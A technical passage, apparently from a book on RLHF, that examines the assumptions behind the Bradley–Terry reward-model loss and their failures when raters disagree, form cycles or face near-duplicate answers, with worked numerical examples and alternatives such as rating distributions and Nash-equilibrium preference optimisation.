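The loss came to language models from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair. A network gave a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. Christiano and colleagues credited the formula to Bradley and Terry, described it as a special case of the Luce rule, and compared the scores to Elo ratings.

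*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the loss to answers to customers' prompts. As in earlier work on summaries, the difference between two answers' rewards represented the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other.

The loss has hardly changed since. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley–Terry version the canonical reward model and implements its loss in one line of code. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a replacement but describes the loss as still a standard component. Many developers no longer train their own reward model, and any assumptions about raters come with the model they borrow. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, takes its rewards from a published model, Skywork-Reward-V2,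 and collects no new human labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that it uses the same formula. In DPO, an answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing the answer to the original model's. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about raters.

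### A free constant for every prompt

Adding the same number to both scores in a comparison leaves the loss unchanged. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the number can differ between prompts. Suppose a reward model gives two answers about cooking scores of 5 and 4, and two answers about tax scores of 1 and −1. If we added 10 to both tax scores, the model would fit the raters' choices just as well, so we cannot tell from those choices whether the better tax answer is better than the worse cooking answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add that if there are several types of rater, the number can also differ by type.

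The 2017 experiments had less of this freedom. Contractors compared clips that began from different situations within one task, so only one constant was free for the whole task. The InstructGPT developers shifted all their scores by a single constant so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. This shift doesn't determine how the scores for one prompt compare with those for another, which depends on how the network generalises.

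A single score therefore means little. *Rufus-Air* reports that its reward model gave high positive scores to both the chosen and the rejected answers in one dataset, but a positive score has no special meaning under this loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* criticizes such scores for providing no trustworthy threshold for accepting an answer.

The free constants matter less when developers train the language model. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. In the solution that Raheja and Pochhi give, the odds of writing one answer instead of another are the original odds multiplied by exp(score lead/β). The prompt's constant cancels because it doesn't change the lead. The unit still matters, since doubling every lead squares the multiplier. Raheja and Pochhi call Bradley–Terry rewards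 "scale-free", but only the zero point is arbitrary here.

### One number per answer

The network scores each answer without its rival as input, so an answer has the same score against every rival. Suppose answers a and b are identical except that a gets a date wrong. Each beats a vague answer c 75% of the time, because nobody checks the date. Their scores must then be equal, so the model predicts that they do equally well against any other rival. But if a rival d gives the correct date, raters may notice the contradiction and choose a over d 30% of the time and b over d 50% of the time. No scores fit all four figures, whether or not the curve is logistic. Some models, such as PairRM, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes in its comparison, avoid the problem by taking both answers as input together.

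The loss also assumes that odds multiply along chains of comparisons. If a rater picks a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 at each step. The odds for a over c must then be 9 to 1, which means picking a 90% of the time. A rater who picks a over c only 80% of the time violates this product rule but still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

### Equal gaps, equal odds

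The Bradley–Terry loss assumes that an answer whose score is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning, however hard the two are to compare. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general model in which each answer has a noise level as well as a score, and the gap between two answers' scores is divided by their combined noise. The usual loss sets every noise level to 1. Sun compares this to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

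Suppose a, b and c have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first two are short, but c is a long proof that is hard to check, so any comparison with c is twice as noisy as the comparison between a and b. Raters then pick a over b 73% of the time, b over c 62% of the time and a over c 73% of the time. Given the first two percentages, the product rule requires the third to be 82%.

If all the answers to a given prompt are equally hard to judge, differences in difficulty between prompts cannot be detected from raters' choices alone. Doubling the noise on a prompt halves every gap between its answers' estimated scores, and the halved gaps still obey the product rule. A good answer to a hard question therefore gets a smaller lead than an equally superior answer to an easy one. Detecting this requires a separate measure of quality. Suppose experts give the two answers to each of two prompts 5 points and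 3 points. If raters are equally noisy on both prompts, the 5-point answer should win equally often on each. If it wins 88% of the time on one and 73% on the other, the assumption of equal noise fails.

### Interchangeable raters

The loss has no term for who made the choice, so it assumes that all raters share one set of scores and one noise level. Shirali and colleagues call this the preference homogeneity assumption and point out that Luce's theory was about individuals. The assumption fails if one rater picks the shorter of two answers in 80 of 100 comparisons and another picks it in 40.

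Having each rater judge the same pairs twice is enough to test whether raters are interchangeable. If they are, and each judgement is independent, a rater who sees a pair again should repeat the earlier choice only as often as two different raters agree. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they had repeated their own choices 90% of the time, they could not have been interchangeable, unless they were remembering their earlier answers. The agreement rate alone can't show whether they were interchangeable. It would be 73% if every labeller had an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer in each pair, but also if 84% of them always picked it and the other 16% never did.

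*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) weakens this assumption by deriving the formula from raters who always make the same choice when they see the same pair, but whose biases differ from person to person. The double exponential errors described earlier then vary from rater to rater instead of from one occasion to the next, so raters may disagree as long as their disagreements follow the pattern these errors produce.

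### Order and ties

The formula also has no term for which answer the rater saw first. Suppose coming first doubles an answer's odds of winning. An answer a that would otherwise beat b 75% of the time then wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Language models used as judges may have the same bias, and Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions for them that includes avoiding position biases.

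Randomising the order removes most of the problem. In the example, a then beats b 72.9% of the time overall. If b has the same advantage over c, the product rule requires a to beat c 87.8% of the time, and the actual figure is 88.3%.

The formula has no place for ties either. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a win for each clip and discarded a pair if the contractor could not compare the clips. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) converted ratings into comparisons and left out pairs with equal ratings. These treatments give different scores. If an answer has 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties, splitting the ties gives odds of 7 to 3 and a score lead of 0.85, while dropping them gives odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of 1.10.

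Raters often say how much better one answer is than another, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to keep only which answer the rater preferred, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

### Mixing raters breaks the product rule

Pooled choices can violate the product rule even when every rater obeys it. Suppose half the raters judge carefully, with odds of 9 to 1 for a over b and for b over c. The product rule then gives them odds of 81 to 1 for a over c. The other half guess, so their odds are 1 to 1 for every pair, which also satisfies the rule.

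| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Guessing raters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.744 |
| Required by the product rule | – | – | 0.845 |

The pooled odds are 7 to 3 at each step, so the product rule requires odds of 49 to 9 for a over c, a win rate of about 84%. But no answer can win more than 75% of the pooled comparisons, because the guessers choose its rival half the time. The pooled rates still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, since the rate for a over c is 0.744, which is more than 0.70. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would give about 0.66, 0.66 and 0.79, which is wrong for all three pairs. An investigator would need about 290 comparisons of each pair for an 80% chance of detecting the violation at the 5% level.

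A single rater whose attention sometimes lapses has the same effect. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which gave reward modelling its Bradley–Terry loss, assumed a 10% chance that the contractor responds at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. If the underlying odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, these lapses reduce each choice rate to 0.86, and the product rule then predicts a rate of 0.974 for A over C. The actual rate is 0.939, so the paper's version of the model breaks the product rule. The standard loss doesn't allow for lapses. If raters do lapse 10% of the time, no answer can win more than 95% of comparisons, and the fitted difference in score between two answers levels off at 2.94 however far apart they are.

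Shirali and colleagues use the product rule to prove that the pooled choices of Bradley–Terry raters need not follow a Bradley–Terry model. In their example, half the raters give three answers scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the other half give them 1, 2 and 4. The violation is small: the pooled raters pick the best answer over the worst 91.7% of the time, while the rule requires 91.9%. Detecting this difference would take nearly 300,000 comparisons of each pair. The size of the violation depends on how the raters differ.

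Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model when raters come from several groups. The bound increases as the groups' choice probabilities move apart. It is separate from the failure of the product rule and applies even with only two answers. In the example above, a lead of 0.85 for a over b matches the pooled rate of 0.70 exactly, and the average loss is 0.61. If the model's input identified which raters were guessing, the average loss could fall to 0.51.

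The pooled rate for a pair does not reveal such groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score combines people's preferences in a particular way that depends partly on who judged which answers.

### When the choice axiom comes in

Developers who train only on pairs do not have to assume independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose raters choose between an answer and two near-copies of another answer the way Debreu's listener chose between the Debussy and the two Beethoven recordings. They pick the first answer 3/5 of the time, whether they see one copy or both. The pairwise loss can fit their pair choices perfectly, and the resulting scores are not predictions of how raters choose among all three answers.

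The axiom matters when raters choose the best of several answers, or rank them, and the loss treats the result as a series of Luce choices. Lambert describes such a loss, based on the Plackett–Luce model, which the developers of the early Starling models used. Fitting this loss to Debreu-like raters' choices from all three answers would give strengths of 3, 1 and 1, which predict that the first answer beats either copy 75% of the time. The true figure is 60%.

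The InstructGPT labellers also ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt, but the developers split each ranking into all its pairs (6 for four answers, 36 for nine) and used the pairwise loss. This avoids the axiom but assumes that the other answers in the list don't affect how a labeller orders any two of them. The pairs are also far from independent, since a ranking can't contain a cycle. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step.

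### Why developers seldom check

A test of the product rule needs comparisons that form a cycle, and preference data rarely contain any. *Rufus-Air* considered three public datasets as sources of prompts: Arena Human Preference, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF. All three supply one chosen and one rejected answer for each comparison, which makes two answers per prompt. Each prompt is then a separate part of the comparison graph with a single line in it. Arena Human Preference has 53,502 usable pairs. With one pair per prompt, the number of independent restrictions is

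53,502 comparisons − 107,004 answers + 53,502 connected parts = 0.

These comparisons therefore cannot test the rule.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote on answers from two competing language models. Arenas provide plenty of data for ranking the models. One had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. But a reward model has to score individual answers, and there are often only N/2 comparisons for N answers. Reliable separate estimates would need a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N ln N. Researchers can therefore use the arena votes to test the product rule for chatbots but not for their individual answers.

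Reward models work because the network calculates scores from features of the text instead of estimating each score separately, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others. This also allows an indirect test of the product rule. Suppose raters prefer detailed answers to brief ones 75% of the time on one set of prompts, and brief answers to evasive ones 75% of the time on another. If style has the same effect on the score everywhere, they should prefer detailed answers to evasive ones 90% of the time on a third set. If the figure is 80%, the product rule may have failed, or detail may matter less on the third set of prompts. A flexible network can fit all three figures by letting the effect of style vary from prompt to prompt.

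The usual measure of a reward model's quality is the share of new pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score. This doesn't help either, because it depends only on the order of the two scores and so would be the same if the true curve were normal instead of logistic.

A direct check would not be very expensive. It needs three answers per prompt and a different rater for each of the three pairs. The investigator labels the answers a, b and c by a rule fixed in advance, such as the order in which an existing reward model ranks them. Under the product rule, the two cycles are equally likely on every prompt, so they should occur about equally often across many prompts. If raters preferred a to b, b to c and a to c with probability 2/3 each, one cycle would be twice as common as the other, and about 300 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

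Comparing answers to different prompts would also create cycles and determine the relative levels of the prompts' scores. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons and see no inherent advantage in restricting raters to answers to the same prompt. But the rater's task would be stranger, such as deciding whether a recipe answers one question better than tax advice answers another.

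## Where raters depart from the assumptions, and what it costs

Most published measurements of cycles concern language models acting as raters, because a model can cheaply judge every pair among three answers. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, asked three models which of two long answers to a question people would prefer. They ran each comparison three times at the models' least random setting and kept the majority verdict. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, they checked whether it also preferred A to C. If B had won both comparisons, the third could not complete a cycle, so they treated the triple as untestable. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't report the number of triples, so the sampling error is unknown. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for the smaller Llama 3 8B,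 using answers from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Much stronger judges are now available, and their rates may be lower.

Both studies test transitivity but not the product rule, which allows cycles as long as the two directions are equally likely. With the strengths of the running example, a rater who obeys the Bradley–Terry formula would produce a cycle in about 18% of triples, more than any of these judges. A rater who picks a over b, b over c and a over c, each 95% of the time, produces a cycle in fewer than 5% of triples but breaks the product rule badly, because the odds of a over c are 19 to 1 and the rule requires 19 × 19, or 361, to 1.

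Chance doesn't explain the judges' cycles well, though, because at this setting their verdicts hardly vary when a comparison is repeated. If a judge gives the same verdict every time, each cycle violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, uses a more informative method. It checks whether strengths fitted to some of the pairs predict the rest. It also compares the number of cycles with the numbers in two simulations of the same comparisons, one using coin tosses and the other using the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. More cycles than in the second simulation would count against the formula. But this method can still miss violations, because it adds both directions of each cycle together and the product rule concerns the difference between them.

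One possible cause of cycles, proposed in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), is that a model switches between several consistent orderings. Pooling its choices would then produce cycles, as pooling votes does for Condorcet's voters. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help little, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found the same patterns with and without the thresholds it used to turn a judge's preferences into verdicts, so the cycles don't seem to come from how researchers score close calls.

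Jahan and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama but hardly changed it for GPT-4o. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 comparisons and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. Unlike the position bias discussed earlier, a preference for longer answers is compatible with the product rule, because length can be part of an answer's score.

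### What the human data can show

There is less evidence about people. The dataset that Jahan and colleagues compiled contains 1.3 million human judgements on about 300,000 questions, but nearly all the judgements come from SHP-2, a collection based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has the higher vote score. These preferences can never form a cycle, because they follow the order of the scores. They cannot reveal unequal odds around a cycle either, since each comparison has only one outcome.

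Some developers accept that people's preferences contain cycles and use the formula anyway. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the reward models that *Rufus-Air* borrows from, says human preferences are often intransitive and calls the Bradley–Terry model a "smooth surrogate" for them. Its pipeline searches for contradictory labels on similar prompts and answers. If the labels form a cycle that conflicts with a trusted reward model, the pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight.

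Labels from this mixture of people and models agreed with human judgement 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones. Labels from people alone reached 81% and 76%, and labels from language models alone 75% and 63%. The improvement suggests that many of the contradictions were mistakes. But a reward model that gives each answer one score cannot represent a genuine cycle. Correcting labels to match it therefore removes genuine cycles along with the mistakes, which makes the cleaned data useless for testing the formula.

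People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed 73% of the time. In the tests by Jahan and colleagues, the best judge matched the human choice 69% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model matched it 68% of the time. The model was a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' scores on nine criteria, such as completeness and coherence, so an answer's overall score was a weighted sum of the nine. The judges were free to break transitivity, but this brought no clear benefit, because a one-point difference could easily be chance with fewer than 1,500 test comparisons.

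### What the score means when raters differ

If raters disagree, what does a single score represent? In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when raters differ in ways hidden from the reward model, the scores rank answers by average win rate, the Borda order described earlier. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend this from the order to the scores themselves. They study a loss with a penalty of weight λ on large scores, which keeps the scores finite. When every pair has equal weight, each answer satisfies

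observed average win rate = λ × score + average win rate predicted by the scores.

An average win rate does not account for how strongly people feel. Suppose that for 70% of raters, a's score is 1 higher than b's, and for the other 30%, b's score is 4 higher than a's. Together, the raters pick a over b 51.7% of the time, so an unpenalised fit to their pooled choices puts a ahead by 0.07. But the average of the raters' own score differences puts b ahead by 0.5. Taking that average assumes that a unit of score means the same for every rater, which choices alone cannot establish, as the comparison of Ann and Ben showed.

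Even under that assumption, pooled pair choices do not determine the raters' average lead. A pooled rate of 60% could come from two raters who each have a lead of 0.41, or from one with a lead of 6.9 and another with a lead of −1.4, whose average is about 2.8. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any method, any amount of data and any error bound, some pair of Bradley–Terry raters will make the method's error exceed that bound.

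The Borda order at least puts a above b when every rater prefers a to b. Ge and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Raising the score of a then also changes the scores of other answers that share its features, so the best overall fit may put b above a even though every rater prefers a. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common convex loss does not help. Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that respects unanimous preferences and also follows the majorities whenever an allowed ranking agrees with all of them. This rule requires whole rankings, which developers rarely collect.

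### Near-copies and perverse incentives

Debreu's objection to the choice axiom becomes a practical problem when raters choose from more than two answers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model on raters' choices.) Given two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other, raters pick each of the first two 30% of the time and the third 40% of the time.

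A loss based on the Luce rule then scores the unpopular answer higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29, so training rewards the language model for writing what most people don't want. With pairwise data, the popular kind scores higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

Xu and colleagues show that, given enough data, this reversal occurs if the popular kind of answer makes up a larger share of the answers in mixed choice sets, those containing both kinds, than the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the popular kind, the starting model writes it 80% of the time, and raters see four answers at once. The popular kind then makes up 66% of the answers in mixed sets but wins only 60% of the choices, so the reward model scores it below the other kind. A starting model that already writes mostly the popular kind is therefore more likely to be trained toward the other.

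They also tested this on a real reward model, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote fuller ones. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions to favour concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it chose between two answers or among four.

After training on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model predicted about 70% of 1,000 test choices correctly. After training on 800 choices from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance. The cause is the same as before. The GPT-3.5 answer won 30% of the choices, more than any single GPT-4 answer, each of which won about 23%. The experiment used only one question and simulated raters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how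 often it matters.

Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices. This works only if raters rank all the answers. Suppose we know only the winner and count it as beating each of the other three. In 100 choices among three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30 times and gains 90 pairwise wins over GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 answers win 70 times but gain only 70 wins over the GPT-3.5 answer, since their other wins are over one another. The GPT-3.5 answer still wins 56% of the pairs between the two models. With complete rankings, the raters who favour GPT-4 would put all three of its answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, and GPT-4 would win these pairs by 210 to 90, which is the correct split. The InstructGPT developers used complete rankings, so they avoided this problem.

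Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method because it learns from pairs. But they show that two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even on pairs. Both methods in effect treat the probability that the language model writes an answer as that answer's strength. Suppose there are 10 ways to word an idea that 60% of people prefer and 100 ways to word its rival. Inclusive learning trains the model to make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The preferred idea then has a total probability of only 15/115, or 13%. Such methods tend to favour long answers because a long answer can usually be worded in more ways than a short one.

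### Duplicates in pairwise data

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training also has a duplication problem, because an answer's average win rate depends on its rivals. Suppose raters compare descriptions of Paris that emphasise romance, art or food. 60% rank them romance, art, food; 15% rank them art, food, romance; and 25% rank them food, art, romance. Romance then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and art beats food 75% of the time. Suppose we then add a second food description that raters find exactly as good as the first. The table gives average win rates, with fitted scores relative to food in brackets.

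| Descriptions compared | Romance | Art | Each food description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.600 (0.77) | 0.575 (0.70) | 0.325 (0) |
| Two about food | 0.600 (0.68) | 0.633 (0.78) | 0.383 (0) |

Art now ranks above romance because its easy wins over food count twice, even though no rater has changed their mind. Like the effects of unbalanced designs described earlier, this reversal could not happen if the pooled choices obeyed the product rule.

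Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies in this way, and propose a weighted version that is not. They treat all possible answers as points in a space and weight each observed answer by the share of the space closer to it than to any other observed answer. The loss multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of its two answers, so near-copies share roughly the weight one answer would have had. In the example, halving the weight of each food description restores the original scores.

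They tried both fits on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of rater. Under the standard fit, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, the rewards hardly changed. They caution that the example doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may be more balanced. The method also needs a measure of distance between texts that matches what raters notice. A poor measure may place two answers close together because they differ only in one wrong date, even though one is much worse.

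### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that developers want good answers and don't need to predict raters' votes. A reward model whose scores are any increasing function of the true ones still gives the best answer the highest score. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss therefore only has to get the order right, which is easier than getting every probability right.

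They assume that each answer has a true score and that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the gap in scores widens. The logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve both meet this assumption. They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with raters' choices is then also likely to agree with the true order. The earlier result that a balanced fit agrees with every majority under strong stochastic transitivity also supports their argument.

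However, the proof requires the reward model to disagree with at most 15% of the raters' choices. If raters agree with one another only 73% of the time, even the best possible model will disagree with at least 16%. Assuming a single true score also excludes the most troublesome cases, such as the Paris example, where the raters have three different rankings and duplication changes the order itself.

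Where the order is right, whether that is enough depends on what the developer does with the scores.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to a prompt | the order of those answers |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model | the gaps between answers to the same prompt |
| Accepting only answers above a fixed score | the levels of scores across prompts |
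| Predicting how often raters will pick an answer | the gaps and the curve |

Doubling or cubing every score doesn't change which of 500 answers is picked as the best, but it does change the result of penalised training. This training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a, b and c from the running example, and β is 0.5. After training, it writes them 76%, 19% and 5% of the time. Doubling the scores keeps the order but changes the shares to 94%, 6% and less than 1%.

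The developer could undo the doubling by doubling β, but no single β can correct an uneven distortion. If raters choose at random 10% of the time, a true lead of 3 on one prompt becomes a fitted lead of 2.28, while a true lead of 6 on another becomes 2.90.

A small β also magnifies small errors. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model writes about romance and art equally often. With the first fit in the Paris example, the trained model would write about romance rather than art about 67% of the time. With the fit after the duplication, it would do so 26% of the time.

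Sun and colleagues tested their reward models only by having them pick the best of 500 answers, partly because retraining a language model for each of more than 12,000 runs would have taken too much computation. Their experiments therefore support the defence for uses that need only the order of the answers.

### What the alternatives drop, and what they lose

Several kinds of model relax one or more of the Bradley–Terry assumptions.

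| Alternative | Assumption it drops | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of winners and losers | the formula for each pair | probabilities for particular pairs |
| Distribution of ratings for each answer | equal noise for all answers | a single number, unless the developer averages |
| Separate scores for each type of rater | interchangeable raters | a ready-made verdict when the types disagree |
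| General preference model | one number per answer | the guarantee that a best answer exists |

The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds are the answer's score. For strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and a balanced design, the average win rates are 11/15, 1/2 and 4/15, so the scores are 1.01, 0 and −1.01. The order is right, but the gaps between scores are about 1.5 times as wide as the true gaps in log-strength.

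In tests with six language models and two datasets, the classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. But the raters were simulated, and their errors followed the logistic formula exactly, so the classifiers' advantage cannot come from avoiding a false assumption about raters. The experiments also do not show how either method performs when raters depart from the formula.

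The same experiments tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. Reward models trained on them picked better answers than those trained on the usual comparisons, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed list of ratings. The probability that a beats b is the probability that a rating drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b. The Bradley–Terry model is the case in which the ratings are continuous and have double exponential errors. If the distributions are unrestricted, even weak transitivity can fail. Suppose a's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, b's to be 1, 6 or 8, and c's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 5/9. All three have an average rating of 5, so a developer who uses only the averages can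 no longer detect the cycle.

The table shows its results on four benchmarks, in percentages, next to those of two models from the AI company DeepSeek. One of those two is a version of PairRM, which reads both answers together.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P | PPE-C | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 27 billion parameters | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| PairRM, 27 billion parameters | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
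| Rating distributions, 32 billion parameters | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

The rating distributions have the highest average, but they use a different and larger language model, so we cannot credit the whole lead to the new loss. Bradley–Terry did best of the three on both PPE benchmarks, the first of which measures agreement with human preferences. The two DeepSeek models make a fairer comparison, and PairRM's extra freedom gave it almost no gain on average there. PairRM was slightly behind Bradley–Terry when RewardBench, whose data may have leaked into training, was left out.

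Models can account for disagreement among raters by giving each type of rater separate scores. These models are easiest to fit when the data record who made each choice. Without that record, the analyst has to infer the types. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify them, so rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to language models' own choices, and the mixture predicts those choices better than a single ordering does. Even with a mixture, the developer has to decide which type of rater the language model should please.

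### Preferences without a single score

General preference models drop the single score. This matters most when majorities form a cycle, because no reward can then agree with every majority, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves for raters with fixed rankings. A model can represent cycles by giving each answer several numbers and calculating the log-odds from both answers' numbers, with a formula that changes sign when the answers swap places. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on a model of this kind and separates its transitive and cyclic parts, much like the Hodge decomposition.

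Two numbers per answer are enough to represent cyclic preferences. Suppose answer 1 has the numbers (x₁, y₁), answer 2 has (x₂, y₂), and the log-odds that the first beats the second are x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. When every y is 1, this is x₁ − x₂, the Bradley–Terry model. When three answers lie 120° apart on a circle of radius 0.9, each beats the next about two times in three, as with Condorcet's voters. To compare every pair among 500 answers, such a model processes each answer once, while a model that reads both answers together must process 124,750 pairs.

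Without a single score, a developer needs another definition of the best language model. Munos and colleagues proposed one in 2023, as did Swamy and colleagues in a similar form. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which two language models each write an answer and the rater picks the winner. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a way of writing answers that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

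If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that answer. In the earlier example, where a beats both b and c 60% of the time but a balanced Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first, the equilibrium is a. For Condorcet's voters, the equilibrium gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, so different people get different answers to the same question even though the rater's preferences have not changed.

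Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. With the standard algorithm, the successive models circle around the equilibrium and only their average approaches it, so developers would have to store and combine many past versions of a language model. The method of Munos and colleagues settles on one model, but it solves a modified game because it penalises departures from a reference model. Wang and colleagues keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest solution, and prove that the solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. They report that this significantly improved language models. But the model also learns from newly written answers during training, which could help even if raters' preferences contained no cycles.
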